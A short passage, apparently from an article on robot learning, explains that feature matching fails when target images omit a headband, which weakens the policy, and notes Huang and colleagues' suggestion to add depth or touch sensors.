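Matching features has a similar limit. When the target images don't show the headband, the features can match only if those from the source images also leave it out, which makes the policy worse at the original task. Huang and colleagues suggest combining their method with depth or touch sensors, which could supply the missing information.
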